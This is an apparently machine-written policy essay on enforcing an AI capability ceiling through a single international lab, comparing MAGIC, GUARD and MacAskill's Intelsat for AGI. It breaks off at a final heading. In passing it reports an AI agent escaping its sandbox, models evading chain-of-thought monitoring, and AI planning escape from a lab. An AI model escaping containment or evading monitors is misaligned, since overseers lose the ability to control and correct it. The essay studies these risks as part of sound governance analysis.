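# A single international AI project as a way to enforce a capability ceiling

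## What a capability ceiling is and what a single project would add

A capability ceiling is an agreed limit on how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) system may be. Its supporters want developers to stop, at least for some years, short of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some of them would enforce the limit by moving all frontier development into one laboratory that many states run together, and banning it everywhere else. Frontier development means training or improving general-purpose AI systems at or beyond the most capable level yet reached. A person can accept the ceiling but reject the single laboratory.

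### Why stop near human level

The case for a ceiling starts from the gap between the AI systems developers can build and those they can control. Developers face the problems of alignment, which is getting a system to try to do the right thing by human standards, and monitoring, which is knowing what the system is doing. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved either problem well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. His admission carries some weight because OpenAI is one of the companies doing the scaling.

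Pachocki described how the present methods fail. Developers can reward a model for following written principles, but the reward covers only situations that arise in training, and the model may act differently in new ones. They can also steer a model towards the good behaviour it learned from human writing, but enough later training on very hard goals can undo this, because the model learns to bend its good-sounding reasoning to fit the goal. To catch such failures, OpenAI relies mainly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. He reported that this check is getting weaker, partly because newer models are much smarter even without writing out their reasoning.

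A ceiling would give researchers time to repair these methods while people can still follow what the models do. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have made another argument, which would hold even if alignment were completely solved. They wrote that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

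Pachocki also gives the main reasons against stopping. He thinks the best argument for building much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and to counter AI that others have built carelessly or with bad intent. He observes that alignment research has so far advanced together with capability. For example, researchers could read a chain of thought only once reasoning models produced one. If that pattern continues, researchers who wait below a ceiling may run out of useful things to learn there.

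Even a developer who wants to wait has trouble doing so alone. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that six weeks is a lot because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause uses up half of a three-month lead. It also brings the world little benefit, because a rival reaches the same capability soon afterwards whether or not its own safeguards are ready.

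Governments add to the pressure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could dominate the world. They define AGI as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They argue that a race driven by this belief tempts both sides to cut corners on safety. They also think China does not yet appear committed to such a race, so American fear of one could help start it.

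### Three ways to draw the line

A capability ceiling has to be defined by a number or a test. The simplest candidate is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer knows it before training begins, and an inspector can estimate it from the chips and the running time without examining the model. Over several years, it also tracks capability fairly well. Pachocki attributes most progress to larger computers and regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way.

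Capability is less closely tied to compute over shorter periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of the same compute. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP and algorithms become twice as efficient within a year. A run at the cap could then produce a model as capable as one that would have needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP when the parties signed, so the capability ceiling would have risen without their agreement.

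Capability tests come closer to measuring what people fear. A ceiling based on them might, for example, forbid any model that can carry out a long AI research project unaided. But the tests are unreliable. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of what it can do are often imprecise or wrong. Pachocki adds that current training improves easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to score, so a model's results may be a poor guide to its other abilities. A test also needs a finished model, so by the time the result comes in, the forbidden model exists and someone could steal it.

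The measure that has drawn most attention since November 2026 is prediction loss. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Prediction loss, also called log-perplexity, measures the result of the first stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model the first three words and look up the probability p that it assigned to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in a text of N tokens gives

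log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and it is the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figures put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 options to 2.1. That looks small for so large a change in ability, and it points to a weakness of the measure as a treaty limit. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities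 would appear at which point on the scale. Negotiators who set a limit of 0.70 would therefore not know which capabilities they were permitting.

The other weakness is that loss leaves out everything a model gains in the second stage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and set out the drawbacks of a limit based on loss. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) relays his comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on a combined capability scale. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A loss limit would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

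According to 凤凰网, Kaplan also warns that a developer could easily adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Companies that hit a limit on pretraining would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers the likelier source of misaligned behaviour. He would therefore track, alongside loss, the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. That seems right, but all three are capability tests and have the same problems as other such tests.

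### Where the frontier stands

In late 2026 AI is ahead of human experts in some fields, most clearly mathematics, and behind them in others. Besides the results OpenAI links to the 0.76 model, the site that published Faisal reported that an OpenAI system had disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, an old problem about how many edges separate the corners of many-dimensional shapes. Pachocki wrote in September that models were becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems.

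AI research is already partly automated. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports figures from a paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Pachocki. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People were still closely involved in about three quarters of that work, but the share is changing so fast that this figure will soon be out of date.

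The pace of AI progress matters to anyone who hopes to set a capability ceiling by treaty. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but takes under five months at the new one. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The trend should be treated with caution because OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code. Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. He also points to a gap between GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest public model, and a stronger one that the company holds internally, so a ceiling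 that applied only to released products would not cover the most advanced models.

With abilities this uneven, no system is likely ever to equal a person at everything, so "roughly human level" needs a different definition. Pachocki points out that AI need not match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous, because it only has to surpass enough of them. A workable definition is based on the abilities on which human control depends. A system at roughly human level may outdo experts in particular fields, but people can still follow what it is doing, and AI research still cannot proceed without them. The mathematics results do not breach such a ceiling, but an AI workforce that designed its own successors would, even if it were mediocre at everything else.

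### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had earlier mentioned that the world could decide whether to slow the whole field as it approached systems able to improve themselves. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published loss figures for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued for perplexity as a shared metric for safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposed using the metric to set limits.

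The proposal rests on two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a developer that wants to pass a capability threshold should first have to show that its safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman favor perplexity as the measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ", and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In a treaty, this would be a relaxation condition, which the parties must meet before they raise the ceiling. Altman and Brockman also explain why the rules must be shared. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped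 a sandbox, a sealed-off training environment, and they say the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

They leave most of the ceiling undefined. Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen if one did not. Faisal adds that they give governments no role and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, because these come from the company's private code. An inspector also could not directly compare companies' scores because, as Mowshowitz explains, different tokenizers (the schemes that cut text into tokens) and different training data produce different numbers. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary under the same title, calls the whole proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That description is fair for the first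 principle until somebody specifies a numerical limit, but harsh on the second, which would at least put the burden of proof on the developer.

### The parts of the single-project idea

A single international project is one way to provide the missing enforcement. It has three parts, which people often treat as one: a joint laboratory that several states fund and staff, a ban on frontier development by anyone else, and a rule about what the laboratory itself may build.

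A joint laboratory can exist without a ban, as a shared laboratory that is one research centre among many, and a ban can exist without a laboratory, as a ceiling that every company and state must respect. Together they make an exclusive project, and only this combination removes the laboratory's lawful competitors. The laboratory can then wait six weeks, or six years, without losing its place to another company. It could also measure all its models on the same text with the same tokenizer, which removes the problem of comparing scores between firms. An exclusive project doesn't settle where the limit should be. It also gives up competition between companies, which Altman and Brockman want to keep as a protection against concentrated power.

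The third part determines what kind of project this is. Suppose the ceiling is a log-perplexity of 0.76, ignoring the faults of that measure. A bound project must stay below the ceiling. Its staff could train, study and apply models as strong as 0.76, but training a stronger model, at 0.70, would be illegal for them, as for anyone else, until the members agreed that the relaxation condition had been met. An exempt project may go above the ceiling that binds everyone else. Its staff could train the 0.70 model inside the laboratory, while a company that did the same would be breaking the law.

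A project exempt from the ceiling needs a different defence from one bound by it. If alignment research depends on studying stronger models, as its history so far suggests, then someone has to build them, and an exempt project could do so without a race. But the most dangerous systems would still be built, and one institution would hold all of them. A bound project avoids both consequences, but its supporters have to explain why a laboratory that is not allowed to build anything above the common limit needs a monopoly.

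Advocates of one exclusive world laboratory, such as the proposed consortium called MAGIC, argue that only a monopoly controlled by many governments can end the race. Others would give the monopoly to the United States and its allies, because they think a coalition of the leading countries could act sooner than the whole world. A third group wants a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, and thinks the danger lies in giving any one project a monopoly. Plans such as *AI 2040: Plan A* would instead have states enforce a ceiling on existing developers, with no joint project.

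## The case for one exclusive world laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that a single institution should have the sole right to develop advanced AI, and that its member states should ban such development everywhere else. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, carried the idea into a draft treaty and then into a longer plan, *A Narrow Path*. The rule about what the laboratory itself may build differs in each version.

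### How MAGIC would work

Hausenloy and colleagues wanted the consortium to be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. To make it exclusive, member states would order cloud-computing companies, whose machines most AI developers rent, to refuse any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Only the consortium could exceed this cap. Members would check one another's enforcement and keep a directory of advanced chips. They would also deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

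Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, gave reasons for the number. A run of 10^24 FLOP was about the size of ChatGPT, and the vast majority of AI development used far less. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had predicted in 1998 that computers would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s. He also cited GPT-4's score in the top tenth on the American bar exam, and forecasts that human-level AI was only a few years away. These are reasons for a low cap, but they do not favour 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. Miotti would leave the final figure, and later changes to it, to the consortium. If the cap is too high, someone could build AGI outside the laboratory, and if it is too low, it holds up harmless work. (His text has these two the wrong way round.)

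The cap would also have to fall as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, the cap would drop to about 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP after three years and about 10^21 after ten.

Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that systems for single tasks, such as medical imaging or fraud detection, would carry on as before. That would be true at first, because such systems need little compute. But a compute cap applies to narrow and general systems alike, so it would ban a specialised biology model above the cap and allow a general chatbot below it. Hausenloy and colleagues were not worried about the chatbot because they thought models of that size took only supervised actions and people could largely control them. That assumption is less plausible now that developers turn models into agents that act on their own and small models keep gaining abilities that used to need large ones.

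Researchers in the laboratory would start with models at the level of GPT-4, the strongest available at the time, and try to match its abilities with designs that people can interpret and that have known limits. If they could prove these designs safe, they would slowly build more capable ones. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

Security would be as strict as at a nuclear weapons site. The computers would not be connected to the internet, and researchers would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring. They would risk prison for leaking secrets, and their contracts would bar them from similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a neutral country such as Singapore as the site. They conceded that so much centralisation could slow safety research, and offered a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories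 as an alternative.

Member states would share the benefits. The first products would be narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Sharing such discoveries with one more member costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would divide the profits from the work these systems automated "equitably", a term the proposal does not define. This order could delay important discoveries. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 came from general-purpose models, which MAGIC would have held back until its narrow systems had done their work. Every state could join the ban and receive benefits, but for security reasons only some would take part in the most advanced research.

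MAGIC is exempt from the cap, and it would have used that exemption from the first day. The cap was roughly the size of the original ChatGPT model, and MAGIC's starting point, GPT-4, was already larger.

### Why its authors want a monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues object to rules under which regulators test an AI system only after a developer has built it. A model could gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, and governments control biological weapons before anyone makes one. Regulators therefore need to monitor a model from before training begins until it ends, and be able to stop the training. The three conclude that this requires "monopolization of development in a centralized facility". American officials reasoned similarly in 1946, when they proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities.

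The argument does not show that training must be confined to one laboratory, because inspectors could watch training at several sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed a treaty that works this way. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the larger permitted training runs would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and an international body could pause a run that alarmed it. This would give regulators the constant oversight that Hausenloy and colleagues ask for, without giving one laboratory a monopoly.

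Their other argument concerns the safety tax, the competitive disadvantage of building a system safely. A developer that keeps its model off the internet, or gives it less compute, ends up with a weaker and less marketable product, so in a competitive market the unsafe system wins. A monopolist can accept this disadvantage because it has no rival to lose to. This argument addresses the problem behind Anthropic's six-week delay. But MAGIC would remove competition only above the cap, and companies would still race one another below it. If nobody could train above the cap, there would be no race there even without a monopoly. The safety tax is therefore a reason for a monopoly only if someone ought to be building above the cap.

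In *Taking control*, Miotti presents the consortium as a way to give the world democratic oversight of a technology that a few companies now control, and to let innovation eventually proceed once scientists and world leaders judge it safe. He also wants the consortium to maintain a "kill switch", a system for halting training runs and withdrawing models in an emergency. Regulators would hold regular drills, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

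The historical precedents are weaker than these arguments. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The protocol shows that states can agree to give up a dangerous technology, but it did not reserve further development of that technology for one laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues also compare MAGIC to CERN, which controls access to its own particle colliders but cannot forbid others to build one.

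They openly set aside whether states would accept the plan and what laws it would need. They imagined that the United States and a few other countries would first impose national moratoria, which could then grow into a treaty. Miotti's timeline in *Taking control* had countries considering a treaty six months after the British AI safety summit of November 2023, and most major AI powers signing it within twelve months. That deadline passed in November 2024 with no such treaty. The proposal also has no voting rule and does not specify who would decide that a system had been proved safe, a role that would carry much of the power over the project.

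### The draft treaty

Miotti (2023) proposed legal text for the cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. States would ban developing, possessing or using any AI system above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Developers of systems between a "danger threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and the moratorium threshold would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence even if they are built with compute below the cap.

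Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a lawyer who read the definition literally could argue that most of their calculations don't count.

The draft treaty contains no exemption for a laboratory. States promise only to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would enforce the treaty, study how to control very powerful AI, and adjust the thresholds. On this reading, the agency's own laboratory would be bound by the cap until the agency raised the thresholds, because any host country would have to forbid it to train above the cap, like everyone else. The agency could raise the thresholds only if it had "compelling evidence" that human-level AI and superintelligence can be built and deployed safely. But it would be judging evidence about its own abilities, and it would have an obvious interest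 in the outcome.

In *Taking control*, from the same autumn, Miotti states the opposite rule, that only MAGIC may develop AI above the moratorium threshold. He describes the treaty there as a way to prepare for an international organisation, so he may have meant the two rules for different stages. They would still produce different research, because an agency bound by the cap would have to rely on theory and on models below it, while MAGIC could build larger models and study them directly.

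### *A Narrow Path* and GUARD

In October 2024 Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan. In Phase 0, countries pass laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, they set up international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undermining those laws. In Phase 2, scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence, and use that knowledge to build "transformative AI", which would automate much human work but stay under human control. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti explained that the 20-year figure is meant to make planners ask whether their measures would last that long.

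The plan relies less on compute than MAGIC did. States would forbid AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and AI whose abilities its developer cannot bound in advance. A developer could meet the last condition by showing, for example, that a model had learned no chemistry. A licensing system would limit general intelligence through several thresholds, including one for the compute used in a training run. Under another, a system that outperforms human remote workers on the same tasks would be treated as if it had crossed the compute threshold, which would catch models that had become powerful through better algorithms.

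A further rule limits the total computing power of a data centre, so that anyone who broke the rules would need a long time to gain from it. A training run of F FLOP in a data centre that performs C operations a second takes at least F/C seconds. If the limit were 10^18 operations a second, for example, an illegal run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, and inspectors would have that long to notice it.

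The ban on AI that improves other AI has become much more demanding since 2024. A reader of the plan's online summary objected that year that the definition, which includes systems found by mathematical optimisation, would cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. Now that AI writes most of the code at a company like Anthropic, a government enforcing the ban would have to change how the leading companies work every day, as well as what they may build next.

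One of two international bodies supporting these rules would be an International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would monitor stocks of chips and check that countries license developers properly. It would depend on national regulators, who are expected to be adequately independent of politics. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of the plan, disputes that they would be, citing cases from Chinese technology, finance and energy regulation.

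The other body is the joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). Its staff would work under the kind of security that protects military secrets, and could do more advanced research than private companies are allowed to do. Miotti argues in the interview that GUARD would keep some of the riskiest and most beneficial work in one guarded place and give states a lawful outlet for their ambitions. A country with a share in GUARD would have less reason to press ahead alone and cross the line into superintelligence, by accident or on purpose.

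The interviewer, Gus Docker, asked whether a country such as Nigeria would receive the benefits, since many of GUARD's discoveries could also be used as weapons. Miotti agreed that a powerful successor to AlphaFold could help someone design a new pathogen, and suggested that GUARD might release some results only to the governments of member states. That would keep the promise of benefits to Nigeria, but every new member would add another government that could misuse or leak the most dangerous results.

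GUARD's staff may go beyond the limits on private companies, but they may not build superintelligence. Whether GUARD is exempt from the ceiling therefore depends on which of these limits "ceiling" refers to.

### The dilemma of an exempt laboratory

Supporters of an exempt project have to explain why it alone may exceed a capability ceiling set for everyone's safety. If AI above the ceiling is safe to build, other states will want to build it too, and the monopoly starts to look like a privilege. If it is unsafe, the laboratory shouldn't build it either, because a system that escapes from an international laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company.

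Defenders can answer that safety depends on who handles something dangerous and where. In Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which have the highest level of containment, biologists study deadly viruses that would be unsafe to keep in an ordinary hospital. PYMNTS, a trade news site, describes a proposal for a joint AI laboratory modeled on these facilities. The comparison works well for theft and misuse. A model that can design a pathogen may be harmless on a guarded computer but lead to many deaths if anyone can download it. A secure laboratory could therefore reasonably work at some levels of capability that would be unsafe for the public.

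Security offers much less protection when the danger comes from the model itself, which, unlike a virus, might plan its escape. In the interview, Miotti similarly compares AI agents to an adversary or a foreign force, and contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which just sit there. The agent that escaped its sandbox at OpenAI was an early example of this danger. Cutting the laboratory off from the internet would help, but people would still read the model's output and act on it, and the member states would want to use its products outside the laboratory. Security against human thieves also has a mixed record. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that a large project can keep a secret. The project kept its secret from the American public, but Soviet spies passed the design of the bomb to Moscow.

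A slower pace is a better but partial reply. With no rivals, researchers could spend years understanding one model before they built the next, and they would know far more when they reached the dangerous level. But they would still reach it unless a rule stopped them. MAGIC's rule is that researchers may move to a more capable model only after they have proved the present one safe. Applied strictly, it would stop them almost at once, because Miotti admits in *Taking control* that AI experts do not yet know how to show that a system is safe. The laboratory would then stay at the level of existing models until somebody found out how, and in practice it would be a bound project. If its managers accepted less than proof, such as their own experts' confidence, the exemption would become real and the dilemma would return in full.

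The most promising reply is to confine the laboratory to safe designs. Hausenloy and colleagues mention cognitive emulations, which copy human-like steps of reasoning so that people can predict their limits, and the open agency model, which separates the part of a system that understands the world from the parts that plan and act. Training compute is only a proxy for danger, and a large system built this way could be safer than a much smaller conventional one, so an exception for such designs would not be arbitrary. But nobody has shown that they work at scale. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that the evidence is thin and that these systems cannot compete with ordinary ones that use more compute.

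If the design is what makes a system safe, though, it isn't obvious why only one laboratory should be allowed to build it. MIRI's treaty would let the international body authorise specialised training runs, for example for medicine, without giving anyone a monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues give one reason to keep some of this research in a closed laboratory. Researchers trying to make systems safer might learn to get the same ability from a smaller model, and anyone who applied that technique to the largest models would make them much more powerful. A single secure laboratory could keep such techniques secret. But this argument only supports guarding particular discoveries, and it would hold even if the laboratory never trained a model above the cap.

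GUARD suggests another solution, which is to set two thresholds. Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. They would allow very high-risk AI only in a joint laboratory and ban extreme-risk AI everywhere until adequate safety measures exist. Under this approach, the joint laboratory would work only on systems whose main danger is theft or misuse, because some others are too dangerous for any laboratory.

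The two lines are hard to place. Miotti says in the interview that scientists cannot yet tell where superintelligence begins. Once they can, he says, developers should stop well short of it, as engineers build a margin of safety into a bridge. While that point is uncertain, the margin has to be wide, which leaves little room between what companies may do and what nobody may do. GUARD's research might then differ little from a licensed company's, and states would have less to gain from joining.

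### Miotti's position in 2026

Miotti now campaigns mainly for a ban. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, a February 2026 Future of Life Institute interview, he called for a worldwide ban on AI that can outsmart and overpower people, and compared the task with regulating tobacco. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes that individual countries first ban superintelligence at home, then build support for a treaty. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends the same sequence for the United Kingdom.

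His colleagues Leahy and Alfour want governments to prohibit superintelligence itself. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, they oppose a ban on new American data centres because it would not address the danger directly and would still allow someone to build dangerous AI.

This main demand no longer includes the joint laboratory. Miotti has not rejected GUARD in these statements, and the change may be tactical, since *A Narrow Path* already put national bans in Phase 0 and the laboratory in Phase 1. Even in that plan, which created GUARD, countries can start to enforce a ceiling before the laboratory exists, though they need the laboratory later to keep the agreement stable. A campaign for the ban alone also avoids the dilemma, because it exempts nobody. But it gives up the outlet that GUARD was meant to provide, so a government that hopes to gain from more powerful AI would have to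 settle for the safety that the ban brings.

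## The case for a monopoly led by the United States and its allies

MAGIC could not start until many states had agreed to it. Other supporters of a single project would begin with the countries that already control the leading AI companies and the supply of advanced chips, and let the rest join later. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, developed the most detailed version, "Intelsat for AGI", in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He named it after the organisation through which the United States and its allies built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

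MacAskill calls his proposal "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" and does not plan to take it further. He published it so that governments would have something concrete to start from if some event suddenly made them want a joint project.

### How Intelsat for AGI would work

Nine countries would found the project. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is even more important to that supply, because its chipmaker TSMC has no substitute at present, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group in the hope of making China more willing to join. Taiwan and China could both buy in later as ordinary members.

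The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, and would own the resulting models. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. To guard against an American takeover, every founder would have access to kill switches for the data centres and hold part of the encrypted model weights.

Members would agree to stop frontier training for AI research outside the project. To implement this, the draft treaty requires anyone in a member country to get the project's approval before training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, and to let the project check that the model is not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". This threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

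Countries that stayed out of the project but respected the line would be "in good standing". They could use the project's models cheaply over the internet, with some restrictions, and trade in AI products. They would also be promised that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty, and would share 10% of the equity. Half of that pool, split evenly among some 190 countries, is less than 0.03% each, but MacAskill expects AGI to be so valuable that even small fractions would be worth a great deal. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

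MacAskill prefers this arrangement to a global project under the United Nations mainly because he thinks it could actually happen. A small group can agree faster, and no rival could block it in the Security Council. He concedes it would be less legitimate and less likely to include China. He also prefers it to a purely American project, because allies could stop one country from using AGI to dominate the rest. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving the allies real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

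### A head start instead of a ceiling

MacAskill's project "eventually builds superintelligence", so it is an exempt project, and the draft treaty sets no capability level at which it would have to stop. He wants the monopoly because a developer without close rivals can choose to go slowly when it matters most, during an intelligence explosion in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

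To gain that freedom, the project would first speed up by funding training runs 3 or 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4, trained in 2022, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030. These figures imply a 10,000-fold increase in eight years, or about 3.2-fold a year. On this trend, a run 3 times larger than expected would give the project a lead of about one year, and a run 10 times larger would give it a lead of two years.

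A lead of that size would be far more comfortable than the few months that now separate American companies. But the project would get it by building dangerous models sooner. If it trains a model two years early and then waits two years, the next model arrives at about the time it would have arrived anyway.

MacAskill accepts this trade because he wants the extra time to come after AI systems can do research, when far more labour will be available for safety work. If these AI researchers are only around human level, he thinks people could control them or even pay them, although they might not be perfectly aligned. This is a good argument for stopping at roughly the level where supporters of a ceiling want to stop, but without a ceiling his project would not have to stop there.

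The members might find it hard to use the option to wait. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he would finance the project by selling equity to governments and companies. Every month of waiting would delay these investors' returns.

He has also grown less sure that the world needs such a project. Forethought reports, in a footnote to the version on the forum LessWrong, that he now thinks it more likely that automated AI research will speed up progress only modestly and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. The events of 2026 count against both reasons, because progress has accelerated sharply and, as Pachocki admits, alignment remains unsolved.

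### Counting the votes

Countries would vote according to their share of the equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing the 10% already mentioned. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy some of it, but only countries could vote.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the vote, could pass them even if every other member objected. This weakens MacAskill's argument that a coalition is safer because few democratic leaders want authoritarian power, which makes the median leader of a group much less likely to want it than a leader picked at random. The argument holds if each country has one vote, but here the US leader is always the median voter, and the other leaders can block only decisions that require their consent.

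In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States holds 52% of the votes, so it can veto a major decision but needs another 14.7 points to pass one. The other founders together hold 15%, so the United States would have to win over almost all of them or find support elsewhere.

The nine founders together would hold 67%. A reader who commented on Forethought's LessWrong post attributed that share to the Five Eyes and objected that they could rule the world by themselves, but five countries would also be one short of the required six. A similar problem does arise if some of the equity carries no votes and the project counts only the votes that somebody can cast, because the American share then grows. Companies cannot vote with the shares they buy, and unsold shares have no owner to vote with them.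 The equity that non-members receive may carry no votes either, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

| Equity that carries votes | Points | American share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% |
| All except the 23 points for sale | 77 | 67.5% |
| The founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% |

The United States holds more than two thirds of the voting equity whenever the total is below 78 points. That would be the case on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23 points on sale, and also if companies bought all 23.

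The six-founder rule would still protect the allies, but it appears only in the summary. The draft treaty itself requires only two thirds of the vote share for a major decision. With 67.5%, the United States could decide alone when to deploy a model or release its weights, and could even amend the treaty. This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill wants real limits on American power over the most important decisions. An allied government would be unwise to sign the treaty until this is corrected.

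For a capability ceiling, the most important decision is whether to train a stronger model. The treaty's list of major decisions includes the choice of company, the limits on a model's values, and the model's deployment, but not training. The United States could therefore order a larger training run on its own authority. The only check is that development must follow a responsible scaling policy, which ties further training to safety measures and needs two thirds of the votes.

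If the allies hold more than a third of the votes, they can block any policy that lacks a firm stopping point. The draft does not specify whether training may continue until a policy is approved, so it is unclear who would be under pressure to give way. Enforcing the project's agreements is also a major decision, so the United States could veto enforcement of the policy against itself. The United States could also probably change the 10^27 limit for outsiders by an ordinary vote, because the treaty lets the project set that number and does not list it among the major decisions.

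### What happened to Intelsat

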